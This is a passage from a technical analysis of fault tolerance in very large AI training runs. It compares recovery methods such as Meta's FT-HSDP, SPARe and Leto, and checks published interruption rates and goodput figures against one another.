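With an MTBI of 18 minutes, Daly's formula shows which improvements matter most:

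| Change | Effective training time |
|---|---|
| None (2.4-second stall, 10-minute restart) | 54% |
| No stalls and no repeated work | 57% |
| Restart time halved to 5 minutes | 71% |
| Restart time cut to about 40 seconds | 90% |

Better checkpoints alone would therefore recover little of the lost time. Epoch AI is right about checkpoint saving, but its broader conclusion does not hold for jobs that take ten minutes to restart all their GPUs after every failure. If failures are as frequent as Meta expects, such jobs already lose a large share of their time at 100,000 GPUs.

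Restarts could still become much shorter. ByteDance cut one stage from 1,047 seconds to less than 5. Leto keeps the model in memory when a process fails and prepares a replacement process on the same GPUs in advance. In a simulation with 131,072 GPUs and a process failure every ten minutes, the job trained productively for more than 95% of the time. Tests on real hardware used at most 72 GPUs, and the method works only if the hardware is still usable after the failure. When a machine has to be replaced, the remaining option is to keep the healthy replicas training while the failed one recovers.

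## Training on without the failed machine

Each replica holds a complete set of weights, so a job with twelve replicas could in principle lose one and still train with eleven. An ordinary synchronous job cannot do this, because all its replicas take part in the same gradient exchange and the communication software must have the full list of members from the start. In February 2026, Salpekar and colleagues published a system from Meta, Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP), that can change this list during a run.

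### An exchange that can lose a member

FT-HSDP still uses NCCL inside each replica, and one failed GPU stops the whole replica. Only the gradient all-reduce connects one replica to another, so it is the only operation that has to survive a failure. An earlier Meta prototype required restarting every node to rebuild the connections, which took several minutes and cancelled most of the benefit.

NCCL is hard to adapt because the GPU runs the whole exchange. GPUs add numbers quickly but are poorly suited to decisions, such as whether an error is serious or which machine to connect to next. Meta's replacement, Fault Tolerant All Reduce (FTAR), leaves the data to the GPU and moves the decisions to the CPU:

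1. CPU threads in the different replicas agree, through a shared service, which replicas are healthy.
2. The CPUs connect the GPUs that hold the same piece of the model in a ring.
3. Each GPU copies part of its gradients into a buffer and signals its CPU, which starts the transfer to the next GPU.
4. When data arrives from the previous GPU, the CPU signals its own GPU to add it.
5. If the data does not arrive in time, the GPU stops waiting and returns an error.

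Meta set the timeout for detecting a failed GPU to 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step. A timeout or a lost connection usually means another machine has failed, so the healthy process keeps its weights in memory and retries with a smaller ring. If the fault is in its own server, such as a bad network card, the process exits.

The extra control has little effect on speed. FTAR occupies two of the H100's 132 processor blocks, compared with four for NCCL's all-reduce. In tests between zones with 2 to 16 GPUs, its bandwidth ranged from 7% below NCCL's to 3% above it. With 16 GPUs, it was slightly faster at every message size.

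### Keeping the weights identical

A failure in the middle of an exchange can leave some GPUs of a healthy replica with the finished sum and others without it. If each GPU went ahead with what it had, the replica's weights would become inconsistent. So rank 0 of each replica checks whether all the other ranks have finished before any weights change. If they have, the replica updates its weights. Otherwise, all its GPUs discard their gradients and repeat the step. Databases use a similar procedure, called two-phase commit, to ensure that a change happens on all machines or on none.

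Each replica determines separately whether to move on to the next step, so healthy replicas can end up one step apart. If replica 0 fails during step 99, replica 1 may already have the complete sum and move on to step 100, while replicas 2 and 3 do not have it. Instead of repeating step 99, replicas 2 and 3 copy the newer weights from replica 1, as a replica does when it returns after a repair.

A returning replica catches up without making the others stop. At the start of each step, every replica reports which step it is ready to train. If three replicas are ready for step 100 and the fourth is at step 96, the fourth copies the weights and optimizer state from the end of step 99 while the others train. It has no gradients of its own, so it contributes zeros:

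sum for step 100 = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + 0

All four replicas receive this sum and apply it to the same weights, so they begin step 101 in the same state. A replica that has fallen behind needs only to copy the current weights, whereas in most replicated systems it would have to repeat the tasks it missed. The healthy GPUs do not change their weights until the end of the step, which leaves about 20 seconds to copy them.

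Each replica also keeps its own place in the training data and continues from there when it returns, so the job neither skips nor repeats any text. A replica that failed much more often than the others would finish its data late, but Salpekar and colleagues have rarely seen this.

With more replicas, a job loses a smaller share of its GPUs in each failure. But each replica then has fewer GPUs to hold the full weights and optimizer state. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved part of the optimizer state to the servers' ordinary memory. A GPU takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch a gigabyte from that memory.

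Meta could not regularly test the software on 100,000 GPUs, so its engineers built a version that runs on CPUs and skips the actual calculations. Tests with this version showed that agreeing on which replicas were healthy would take 9 seconds at full scale. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later had the same delay.

### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues tested FT-HSDP at full scale once. They trained a model with several trillion parameters on 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each, spread over four buildings, and deliberately stopped one replica.

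| Stage | Replicas training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 12 | 450 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU |
| Failure | None | All GPUs stalled for about 3 minutes |
| During the repair | 11 | 450 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU |
| Return | None | All GPUs stalled for about 100 seconds |
| After the return | 12 | 450 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU |

The job ran as fast per GPU as it did without FT-HSDP, so the protection had no measurable cost while nothing was broken.

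The three-minute stall was twice as long as the engineers had expected. The timeout took 60 seconds, and repeating the interrupted step took about 20. A system that smooths changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a bug that rebuilt connections unnecessarily added another 45. Meta has fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power delay, which should cut the stall to about 1.5 minutes, but it has not yet repeated the test.

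Training stalls when a replica returns, for two reasons. The replica's first step is slow because it still has to load its first batch of data. It may also arrive late in a step, and the others then wait, up to a set limit, so that they can use it in the next step. Waiting is rarely worthwhile, because eleven replicas that each wait 1.8 seconds together lose about as much time as the twelfth gains by joining one 20-second step earlier.

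These are the losses from one failure, if a full repair takes ten minutes and includes both stalls:

| Loss | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Full restart: all GPUs for 10 minutes | 16,400 |
| FT-HSDP: all GPUs for 3 minutes | 4,900 |
| FT-HSDP: all GPUs for 100 seconds | 2,700 |
| FT-HSDP: one replica for the other 5.3 minutes | 700 |
| FT-HSDP in total | 8,400 |

FT-HSDP roughly halves the loss from a failure. More than 90% of the remaining loss comes from the two stalls, so shortening them would help far more than repairing the failed replica sooner.

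### Is it really 80%?

Salpekar and colleagues conclude that FT-HSDP raises effective training time from 44% to 80% when a failure occurs every 18 minutes. Their printed formula multiplies the seven minutes with a missing replica by 11/18, which would give only 68%. The correct fraction is 11/12, because 11 of the 12 replicas are training:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The 80% is therefore the right answer to the calculation they intended, but that calculation includes only the three-minute stall. If the 100 seconds on return also count, 5.3 minutes remain in which 11 replicas train:

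(8 + 5.33 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 72%

Cutting the stall after each failure to 1.5 minutes would bring the result to 79%. The benefit would be smaller if failures came only once every 50 minutes, as the failure rate in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs would imply.

| Method | Failure every 18 minutes | Failure every 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Full restart | 44% | 80% |
| FT-HSDP, both measured stalls | 72% | 90% |
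| FT-HSDP, after the two fixes | 79% | 93% |

These figures assume evenly spaced failures. If failures come at random, FT-HSDP with its measured stalls leaves about 75% of the time for training, which is 18 percentage points more than full restarts leave, rather than 28 points more. The potential gain is much smaller on smaller clusters, since the job on 32,000 GPUs lost only 3 to 5% of its time with ordinary restarts.

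The measurements also come from one failure, which the engineers caused themselves. A real fault that slows a replica without stopping it, or one that affects several replicas at once, could take longer to handle.

### Does the model learn as well?

When a replica is missing, each step trains on a smaller batch of text, which makes the gradient estimate noisier. If the share of healthy replicas is *h*, the random error grows by a factor of 1/√*h*. Multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by √*h* keeps the random part of the update the same size. With 11 of 12 replicas, √(11/12) = 0.957, so the learning rate falls by 4.3%.

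Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on 256 H100s with mixture-of-experts models that used three billion parameters per token. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens and began removing replicas after 200 billion. In the harshest case, they removed three replicas for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps.

After training on the same number of tokens, the models had almost the same loss as models trained without failures. They also did about equally well on separate sets of code, mathematics, reasoning and general text. The loss fluctuated more for a while after a failure, especially with three replicas missing. The square-root adjustment reduced these fluctuations, and lowering the learning rate in direct proportion to the number of replicas generally worked less well.

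This is less certain at full scale, as Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that companies routinely choose training settings on small models because nobody can afford to repeat a full-size run. But the harshest test had only two absences, both much longer than Meta expects at full scale. On 100,000 GPUs, 11,000 steps would take 61 hours and contain about 200 failures, each removing one replica for about 30 steps.

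Training without the failed replica should still do little damage, because a step with 11 replicas is an ordinary training step on a slightly smaller batch, and the missing replica trains on its text later. According to ServerNews, Meta has also used this approach at Prometheus, where the other replicas repeat the interrupted step and continue when one fails.

Google used a similar method to train Gemini 2.5. According to its 2025 report, training continued with fewer slices, or groups of TPU chips, after a local failure. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the job had to wait for healthy machines. While a slice was missing, the job ran at about 97% of its normal throughput. This is stronger evidence that the method works in practice than Meta's single test, because it comes from a full production run. It does not show how the same model would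 have turned out if no slices had been missing.

### Giving the work to other GPUs

A job can also keep the full batch by passing the failed machine's work to others. ReCycle, a 2024 system, does this for pipelined training. If a GPU holding one pipeline stage fails, GPUs holding the same stage in the other replicas process its micro-batches, partly during time when they would have been idle.

If one of 12 replicas loses a stage, rerouting gives each of the 11 remaining GPUs with that stage 1/11 more work. Without idle time to absorb it, each step takes 9% longer and throughput falls to 92%, the same as if the job had dropped the whole replica. Rerouting does better if a second failure then hits a different stage in another replica. Throughput stays at about 92%, while dropping both replicas would cut it to 83%.

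Oobleck, from 2023, plans pipelines of different lengths in advance and rebuilds them from the surviving nodes after a failure. Salpekar and colleagues see two obstacles to using either system at their scale. Pipeline traffic might have to cross slower links between buildings, and the GPUs would have to rebuild their NCCL connections.

### Computing some of the work twice

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, propose keeping backup assignments for every part of the batch. Four replicas might divide a batch into parts A to D like this:

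| Replica | First part | Backup part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | D |
| 4 | D | A |

As long as all four replicas work, each computes only its first part. If replica 1 fails, replica 4 computes A after D, and every step takes twice as long because the other replicas have to wait for it. If replica 3 fails too, steps don't get any longer, because replica 2 can compute B and C while replica 4 computes D and A. But if replicas 1 and 4 both fail, no working replica has A, and the job has to restart.

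Larger jobs can keep more backups. With *N* replicas and *r* assignments for each part, the average number of failures before a restart is approximately

Γ(1/*r*)/*r* × *N*^(1 − 1/*r*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With 600 replicas and 20 assignments, SPARe could survive about 426 failures. It would compute 2.8 times as much as a job without failures, while ordinary replication would compute everything 20 times.

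The evidence for faster training comes from a simulation of 600,000 H100s with a failure every five minutes and restarts that take an hour. Jobs that relied on checkpoints alone made almost no progress. The table shows the best training times for the other two methods, relative to a run without failures:

| Replicas | SPARe | Ordinary replication |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.92 | 6.07 |
| 600 | 2.49 | 4.27 |
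| 1,000 | 2.34 | 3.88 |

SPARe was clearly the better of the two, but even its best result was only 43% of full training speed. The simulation also assumes that the job detects a failure during the next gradient exchange and forms a smaller group in 0.1 seconds. Meta's test had a 60-second timeout and a three-minute stall. With a failure every five minutes, delays that long would eliminate most of SPARe's advantage.

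The simulation did not include FT-HSDP. With FT-HSDP's measured stalls, the GPUs would sit idle for 4.7 minutes out of every five at this failure rate, and for 3.2 minutes after Meta's fixes. Neither method would therefore work well on 600,000 GPUs unless detection became much faster. If it did, dropping a replica would usually lose less throughput. After the first failure in a job with 12 replicas, SPARe would double the length of each step to recover one twelfth of the batch, while FT-HSDP would train without that twelfth. SPARe's extra computation makes sense mainly if every update has to use the full batch.

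### Recovering on the same GPU

When a failure leaves the hardware usable, *Leto* avoids losing a replica or repeating work. The weights survive because a separate program holds them in memory, and the replacement process waiting on the same GPU is already connected to the other GPUs.

Kim and colleagues had to solve three problems to make this safe:

- The memory fault that killed the process may have destroyed some of the weights. Leto keeps extra data in the server's ordinary memory from which it can reconstruct them.
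- The process may have died in the middle of an update. Leto updates the weights in small blocks and continues from the last complete block.
- The waiting process takes up GPU memory. If training needs that memory, Leto frees it and prepares the process again later.

On clusters of 6 and 72 A100s, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing systems. Productive training time rose by up to 13.7 percentage points.

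How much this would help a large job depends on what share of failures leave the hardware intact. Kim and colleagues cite 23% from ByteDance's large jobs and 73% from a study of a 256-GPU cluster. Suppose that recovery on the same GPU took no time and every other failure caused a ten-minute restart. With a failure every 18 minutes, effective training time would rise from 44% to 57% if the share were 23%, and to 85% if it were 73%. Leto's simulated result of more than 95% includes only failures that Leto can handle, so it is not directly comparable with Meta's 72%.

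### A comparison on the same machines

Researchers usually test a recovery method only on the kind of training they designed it for. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight methods across seven ways of organising training, all on the same eight V100 GPUs.

Aljbab and Barrak first stopped one worker with no protection in place. Training halted in six of the eight set-ups, including every one that used ordinary all-reduce, pipeline or tensor parallelism. The other workers detected the failure only when the timeout expired, after ten minutes by default or 30 seconds in the one set-up where the researchers had shortened it.

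The two set-ups that continued don't require every worker to finish together. In one, a central server collected gradients and waited at most five seconds for each round. When one of the seven workers failed, throughput fell by 13.7%, close to that worker's 14.3% share. In the other, each GPU averaged its weights only with its neighbours. Throughput rose by 18% after a failure because two GPUs had one fewer neighbour to wait for, but the model learned no faster. Throughput alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a job has survived a failure.

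Restoring the weights from another server's memory would take an estimated 17 milliseconds, compared with 155 from disk. But saving them to that memory slowed normal training by 3.8%, compared with only 0.5% for saving to disk. Reconnecting the workers would take an estimated two to ten seconds with either method, so the faster restore would shorten the recovery very little. Training would finish sooner with the disk method unless failures came every few seconds.

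Two crashes at once were much harder to survive. Most of the tested set-ups halted even when a copy of the weights was available, because the surviving GPUs could not form a new group. Only the set-up in which GPUs averaged with their neighbours recovered reliably. This supports Meta's decision to build an exchange whose members can change, rather than just save the weights faster.

The measured overheads do not apply to large runs. Copying weights to another server slowed some set-ups by more than 160%, mainly because their steps took only 33 milliseconds. Aljbab and Barrak observed recovery directly in only 10 of 133 workable combinations and calculated minimum recovery times for the rest. They did not test FT-HSDP, SPARe or Leto.

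### What eight idle GPUs are worth

None of these methods removes the need for replacements. Meta keeps eight hot spares in each 72-GPU NVLink domain at Prometheus. A failed GPU still interrupts the job, but the job can resume sooner because a replacement is already connected to the same fast links.

This approach leaves one ninth of the GPUs, or 11%, inactive. Lee and colleagues report a goodput of more than 85% for pre-training at Prometheus. If that figure covers only the 64 active GPUs out of every 72, the productive share of all installed GPUs could be as low as 76%.

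For a job that restarts completely after each failure, the spares pay for themselves if roughly

time saved per interruption > share of GPUs held back × MTBI

At Prometheus's rate of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 GPUs stops every 28 minutes. To be worthwhile, the spares would have to shorten each stop by about three minutes, which is plausible because Meta has needed up to five minutes to find replacements without spares. On 16,384 GPUs, the job would stop every 2.9 hours and the spares would have to save 19 minutes per stop, more than the whole restart takes.

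A faster replacement saves much less if only one replica stops. With 12 replicas and the same failure rate, the spares would have to bring the replica back 38 minutes sooner. They might if the alternative is waiting for someone to repair a rack.

A few spare racks would be a cheaper way to replace broken GPUs quickly, but a GPU in another rack cannot join the failed GPU's NVLink domain. The job would therefore lose all 72 of that domain's GPUs until the repair. If every interruption removed one domain for a day, about 3.7% of the GPUs would be out of use on average. The loss would reach 11% only if repairs took three days. Many interruptions need no repair, so the real loss would probably be lower.

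At one failure per 47,000 GPU-hours and one day per repair, a domain would have two or more broken GPUs less than 0.1% of the time, so failures alone would not justify eight spares in every domain. Part of the difference may be that repairs take several GPUs out of service at once, since eight GPUs make up two complete nodes in a standard NVL72 rack. Keeping eight spares also leaves 64 GPUs, which divide evenly into groups of 8, 16 or 32, whereas the 71 left by a single spare do not. If a model's layout would leave eight GPUs unused anyway, keeping them as spares takes almost no additional computing capacity away from training.

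### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to continue after a failure because some GPUs generate attempts at tasks while others train the model on the results. The generating GPUs work in small, independent groups, so a failed group only reduces the supply of new attempts.

RobustRL, the system described in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*, uses this to restart only the part that failed. If a generating machine fails, RobustRL replaces it while everything else continues. If a training machine fails, one of the generating machines can take its place while the others continue their attempts. The trainer then sends its weights over direct connections between machines, so the two sides can reconnect without rebuilding one large group.

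## What published runs report about interruptions and useful time

A few companies have published how often their large training runs stopped and how much of the time went into useful training. They use different units and definitions, so 97% useful time at one company is not necessarily better than 90% at another. Interruption rates are easier to compare because most can be converted to GPU-hours per interruption.

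### Converting the figures

GPU-hours per interruption = number of GPUs × hours of running ÷ number of interruptions

- Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or 21.2 million GPU-hours. Dividing by its 419 unexpected interruptions gives 50,700, and dividing by all 466 gives 45,600.
- For Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs each, 1,000 servers provide 192,000 GPU-hours a day, and 192,000 ÷ 2.3 = 83,500.
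- Their estimate for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes, and 100,000 × 0.3 hours = 30,000.
- For the Muse Wonder models, which Meta trained on its Prometheus cluster, Lee and colleagues give the rate directly, as about 47,000.

| Run | Hardware | GPU-hours per interruption | Useful time | What counts as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | TPU v4 chips | – | 97% | Time not lost to errors and recovery |
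| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 50,700 unexpected, 45,600 in all | Over 90% | Time not lost to restarts and repeated work |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips | – | 93.4% | Time spent computing, including repeated steps |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 GPUs | – | 97% | Productive time since the start of the run |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job (2026) | 32,000 H100s | 83,500 | 95–97% | Described as effective training time |
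| Meta's estimate (2026) | 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 44% | Time not spent restarting |
| Muse Wonder, pre-training (2026) | GB200s and GB300s | 47,000 | Over 85% | Described as goodput |
| Muse Wonder, reinforcement learning (2026) | GB200s and GB300s | 47,000 | Over 90% | Described as goodput |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GPUs in NVL72 racks | – | 77.0% | Time spent on steps kept in the final model |

The 47,000 is an overall figure for the Muse Wonder runs, not a separate measurement for each kind of training. Years are publication years.

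*Resilient AI*, a set of Meta slides by Rabinovitsj, defines effective training time as 1 − (restart overhead + lost progress) / total expected training time. The expected time could mean either the planned time or the time the run actually took. If a run needs 100 hours of useful training and loses another 10, the result is 90% using the planned 100 hours and 91% using the actual 110. The gap grows with the losses. If the same run loses 50 hours, the results are 50% and 67%.

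Companies also differ in what they count as an interruption. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* counts every interruption of a customer's work that Google's systems can observe, such as a GPU error code. A company that counts only complete stops of one large job would report a longer time between interruptions on the same machines.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 38,236 failures with a clear error and 5,948 without one to the three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. These counts probably cover ByteDance's whole training platform, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for this run. If all of them came from this run, it would have failed every 2.9 minutes on average. With 97% effective training time, it would have had to recover from each failure in about five seconds.

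The failure rate of ByteDance's earlier MegaScale run is also hard to calculate. The run recovered from more than 100 failures in several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs. With 100 failures on 10,000 GPUs, the rate would be about one per 50,000 GPU-hours if the run lasted three weeks, but one per 100,000 if it lasted six.

### Prometheus from the first phase to the target

Prometheus has the longest published history of interruptions for a cluster of current GPUs. ServerNews gives Meta's figures per 8,000 GPUs a day, while Lee and colleagues give GPU-hours. This table converts each into the other:

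| Period | Interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption | Average time between stops on 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 1,000 | 192 | 86 seconds |
| About a year later | 11 | 17,500 | 2.2 hours |
| Muse Wonder runs | 4.1 | 47,000 | 5.9 hours |
| After later fixes | 3.6 | 54,000 | 6.8 hours |
| Target | 2 | 96,000 | 12 hours |

No single job could have trained properly on 8,000 GPUs at the first rate. If interruptions came at random and each restart took four minutes, the job would have made progress about 6% of the time, without subtracting the time spent repeating lost steps. The early count therefore probably includes many small jobs or tests on newly installed machines. If so, the 99% fall shows how quickly Meta got a new cluster working, but not how much more reliable its large training runs became.

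Hot spares cannot explain the gap between the 11 interruptions a day and the Muse Wonder rate. Counting all 72 GPUs in each domain, instead of only the 64 active ones, would raise the figure of 17,500 GPU-hours only to 19,600.

Meta's target of two interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs works out to 96,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, close to its other target of 100,000. The 47,000 and 11-a-day figures are therefore more likely to describe different jobs or periods than to come from incompatible calculations. Lee and colleagues tie the 47,000 figure specifically to the Muse Wonder runs. The 11-a-day figure may also cover other jobs on Prometheus, or may predate those runs.

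The same hardware could also produce both figures if Meta counted every replica failure in the 11 a day but only complete stops in the 47,000. ServerNews describes an interruption as almost any fault that makes a job stop and return to its last checkpoint, but when one replica fails at Prometheus, the others can continue.

For frontier training, 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption is the better guide because it comes from identified runs. But we can't tell from it how quickly those runs recovered unless we also know how many GPUs they used. At 85% goodput, a job on 16,384 GPUs would recover slowly, losing 26 minutes per interruption, while a job on 100,000 would recover quickly, losing only 4 minutes.

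Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about one million GPUs working in lockstep. A job using all of them would stop about every 3 minutes at the latest interruption rate, or every 6 minutes if Meta reached its target of 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Better hardware alone would therefore not be enough at that size.

### Google's 93%

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several TPU pods in different data centres. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. According to the *Gemini 2.5* report, about half of the remaining 6.6% was spent reconfiguring the job after failures, and the other half was lost in rare cases when the system could not reconfigure itself.

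These figures are consistent. Half of the lost time is about two minutes an hour, enough for four reconfigurations of 30 seconds each, or about 100 ordinary interruptions a day. The rare cases account for the other half, about 48 minutes a day. If each one caused a delay of at least ten minutes, there were fewer than five a day. Google could therefore save as much time by eliminating these few cases as by making every ordinary recovery instantaneous.

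Without this quick reconfiguration, four interruptions an hour, at ten minutes each, could have taken up 40 minutes of every hour.

The rate per chip can't be calculated because Google does not give the number of pods. At four interruptions an hour, two pods would average one interruption every 4,500 chip-hours, and ten pods would average one every 22,400. Even an exact rate would not show whether TPUs or GPUs are more reliable, because they are different units of hardware.

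Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, call the 93% goodput and define goodput as the rate of effective training progress. But about 4.5% of the steps that the chips computed were replays or rollbacks. Removing them leaves

0.934 × (1 − 0.045) = 89%

This is closer to what Reflection measured for Beam, which counted only the steps that contributed to the final model. It still leaves out the 3% of throughput that the Gemini 2.5 training run lost whenever one slice of chips was missing.

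Jouppi and colleagues report a similar measure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on older chips and at a smaller scale. Google's recovery methods improved between the two runs, but useful time still fell by about four percentage points. The later run's larger size may have outweighed the improvement, although repeated steps might be counted differently in the two figures.

### One run, two results

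Reported goodput can depend heavily on the period measured. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives goodput for Reflection's Beam as 77.0% over the full 21.9 days of pre-training and 92.3% over the last 3.4 days, after engineers had fixed several problems. Publishing only the second figure would make the cluster look much more reliable than it was over the full run.

The whole run had 16.9 productive days, 3.1 of them in the last period. That leaves 13.7 productive days out of 18.5, or 74%, for the earlier part of the run.

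Part of this low figure comes from the 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other purposes, not from faults. Goodput in the last period was so high that at most about a quarter of a day of this use could have fallen there, so nearly all of it came earlier. Excluding that time, goodput before the fixes was 80 to 82%. The fixes may therefore have added 10 to 12 percentage points, rather than the 18 that a direct comparison gives.

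The improvement only partly carried over to later training on longer texts. Goodput was 81.3% over 69 hours with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 86.1% over 25 hours with texts of up to 512,000. These stages were short, so one long interruption could have a large effect. In a 25-hour run, a stop of two and a half hours lowers goodput by 10 percentage points.

### GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3

In a 2025 video, OpenAI's engineers discussed the pre-training of GPT-4.5 in general terms but gave no interruption rate to include in the table. They said failures were frequent early in the run and became rarer as they found the causes. Several problems that had looked unrelated came from one rare bug in PyTorch's function for adding numbers. Some crashes from such a bug resemble hardware faults, which can make hardware look less reliable than it is.

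DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 reports 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with no rollbacks and no irrecoverable loss spikes. The run may still have been interrupted. At Llama 3's rate of one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, a run of this size would have had about 53, or one a day. DeepSeek probably meant that it never rolled back because training had gone wrong, and was not counting ordinary restarts from the latest checkpoint.

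DeepSeek's GPU-hour total does not show how much time the run lost. The total equals 14.8 trillion training tokens multiplied by 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated it from the normal training speed, which would leave out time spent on restarts.

### More reliable GPUs or faster recovery?

Reliability per GPU seems to have improved between Meta's two H100 jobs. The 32,000-GPU job stopped about every 2.6 hours, roughly as often as Llama 3, even though it had twice as many GPUs. It ran for 65% more GPU-hours between interruptions than Llama 3 did between unexpected interruptions.

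However, failure rates show no steady trend across all of Meta's clusters. One of its two A100 research clusters had a failure every 29,500 GPU-hours and the other every 82,000, so an older machine in a good cluster could be as reliable as an H100 in the later job. Meta expects one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours on 100,000 GPUs, which is worse than Llama 3's rate. The newer GPUs at Prometheus had about the same failure rate as Llama 3's during the Muse Wonder runs.

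Newer GPUs do more work in each hour, though. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, so 47,000 GB200-hours provide as much peak computing as 119,000 H100-hours. Per unit of peak computing, the Muse Wonder runs stopped less than half as often as Llama 3 and about 30% less often than the 32,000-GPU job. This comparison treats all the GPUs at Prometheus as GB200s and assumes the runs used a similar share of their peak. It suggests that a company can now do more training between interruptions, even if each GPU fails as often as before.

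The evidence for faster recovery is stronger. If interruptions caused all the lost time, then

time lost per interruption = (1 − useful share) × time between interruptions

| Run | Time between interruptions | Share of time lost | Lost per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.8 hours | Under 10% | Under 17 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 2.6 hours | 3–5% | 5–8 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15 minutes (assumed) | 6.6% | 1 minute |

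Vashishtha gives the example of a job that fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. After each failure, it repeats 15 minutes of work on average and takes another 15 to restart, so it loses a sixth of its time. Llama 3 lost a smaller share of its time than this simple calculation suggests.

The formula can also separate the effects of reliability and recovery in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. If the job had kept its own recovery time but had Llama 3's rate of unexpected interruptions, its effective training time would have been 92 to 95%. If it had kept its own interruption rate but lost 17 minutes each time, the figure would have been about 89%. Faster recovery therefore contributed more than fewer interruptions did if Llama 3's losses were close to the 10% limit. Those losses may have been smaller, because Llama 3's effective training time is given only as "over 90%".

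For Gemini 2.5, recovery mattered more, because hardware failures still interrupted the run several times an hour. Google's hardware also makes replacements easier. Jouppi and colleagues describe the optical switches that Google introduced with TPU v4 to connect blocks of 64 chips. If a block fails, the scheduler can replace it with any free block in the pod, while a job on older TPUs needed adjacent chips.

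These optical switches reduce how reliable each host computer has to be. A pod of Ironwood chips, Google's 2025 generation, has 2,304 hosts. Without the switches, each host would have to be available more than 99.9% of the time for large jobs to have high goodput. Even at 99.9%, about two hosts would be out of service at any moment.

Recovery has therefore probably improved more than reliability per GPU. Reliability still matters, because for a job on 100,000 GPUs that stops every 18 minutes, halving the failure rate helps as much as halving the time lost to each failure.

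### What companies leave out

Every interruption rate in the first table comes from Meta, whose clusters may have more or fewer faults than those of other companies. The figures for Google, ByteDance and Reflection can't be used to check this because they cover useful time and include no comparable interruption rate. Useful time can be high because the machines are reliable, recovery is quick or the job is small.

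Some of the rates appear in papers that also propose a solution. Salpekar and colleagues introduce a system for continuing training after failures, which helps most when failures are frequent, so their estimate for 100,000 GPUs needs more support than a measurement would.

Goodput usually leaves out hardware that a company holds in reserve. Google Cloud estimates that companies may have to buy 10 to 20% extra hardware as a buffer against failures. Meta's eight spares for every 64 active GPUs at Prometheus add 12.5%. A pod of Google's Ironwood chips can have the same ratio. It has 144 blocks of 64 chips, and four 2,048-chip jobs use 128 blocks in total, leaving 16 as possible replacements. Google can run other work on free blocks, so they are not necessarily idle.

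Planned maintenance can also change the interruption rate on the same hardware. In 2024, Meta described updating its servers in small groups, taking each group out of service to install all pending updates before moving on to the next. Larger groups mean fewer interruptions for a job that uses the whole cluster, but more servers are unavailable at once. If each group contains 1% of the servers, updating them all can interrupt the job 100 times. With groups of 2%, it can interrupt the job only 50 times, so the job runs longer between interruptions, but the cluster needs twice as many spare servers.

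Meta tries to keep large training jobs out of these maintenance rounds, so an interruption count that includes maintenance depends partly on scheduling. Leaving maintenance out can make a cluster look more productive than it is. Planned events made up 10% of all interruptions for Llama 3.

These omissions matter to anyone estimating how much computing went into a model. Such estimates often multiply the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the length of the run, MFU and the share of useful time. Replacing Beam's 77% with ByteDance's 97% would raise the result by 26%. Similarly, a company that assumes 77% would plan for about 12,600 GPUs to get the useful time it would expect from 10,000 at 97%.

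A more useful disclosure would give the number of GPUs, the length of the run, all planned and unplanned interruptions, the repeated steps and the spare hardware. Llama 3's figures include most of this, although Meta gives its effective training time only as a lower limit. Beam's figures come with a strict definition and cover both the poor early period and the later improvement. A company that releases only its best week could report higher goodput than either, even if its full run went worse.

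## Energy used while GPUs wait

Stalls waste electricity as well as time, and the energy wasted per lost hour depends on whether the GPUs are waiting or repeating work. A waiting GPU draws less power than one that is computing, but a GPU repeating lost steps draws full power.

### Power in each phase

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports GPU power logged at sub-second intervals on one node while training the OLMo models. The H100s averaged more than 600 watts each during training, over 85% of their 700-watt limit. While the job saved a checkpoint, they each drew just over 100 watts.

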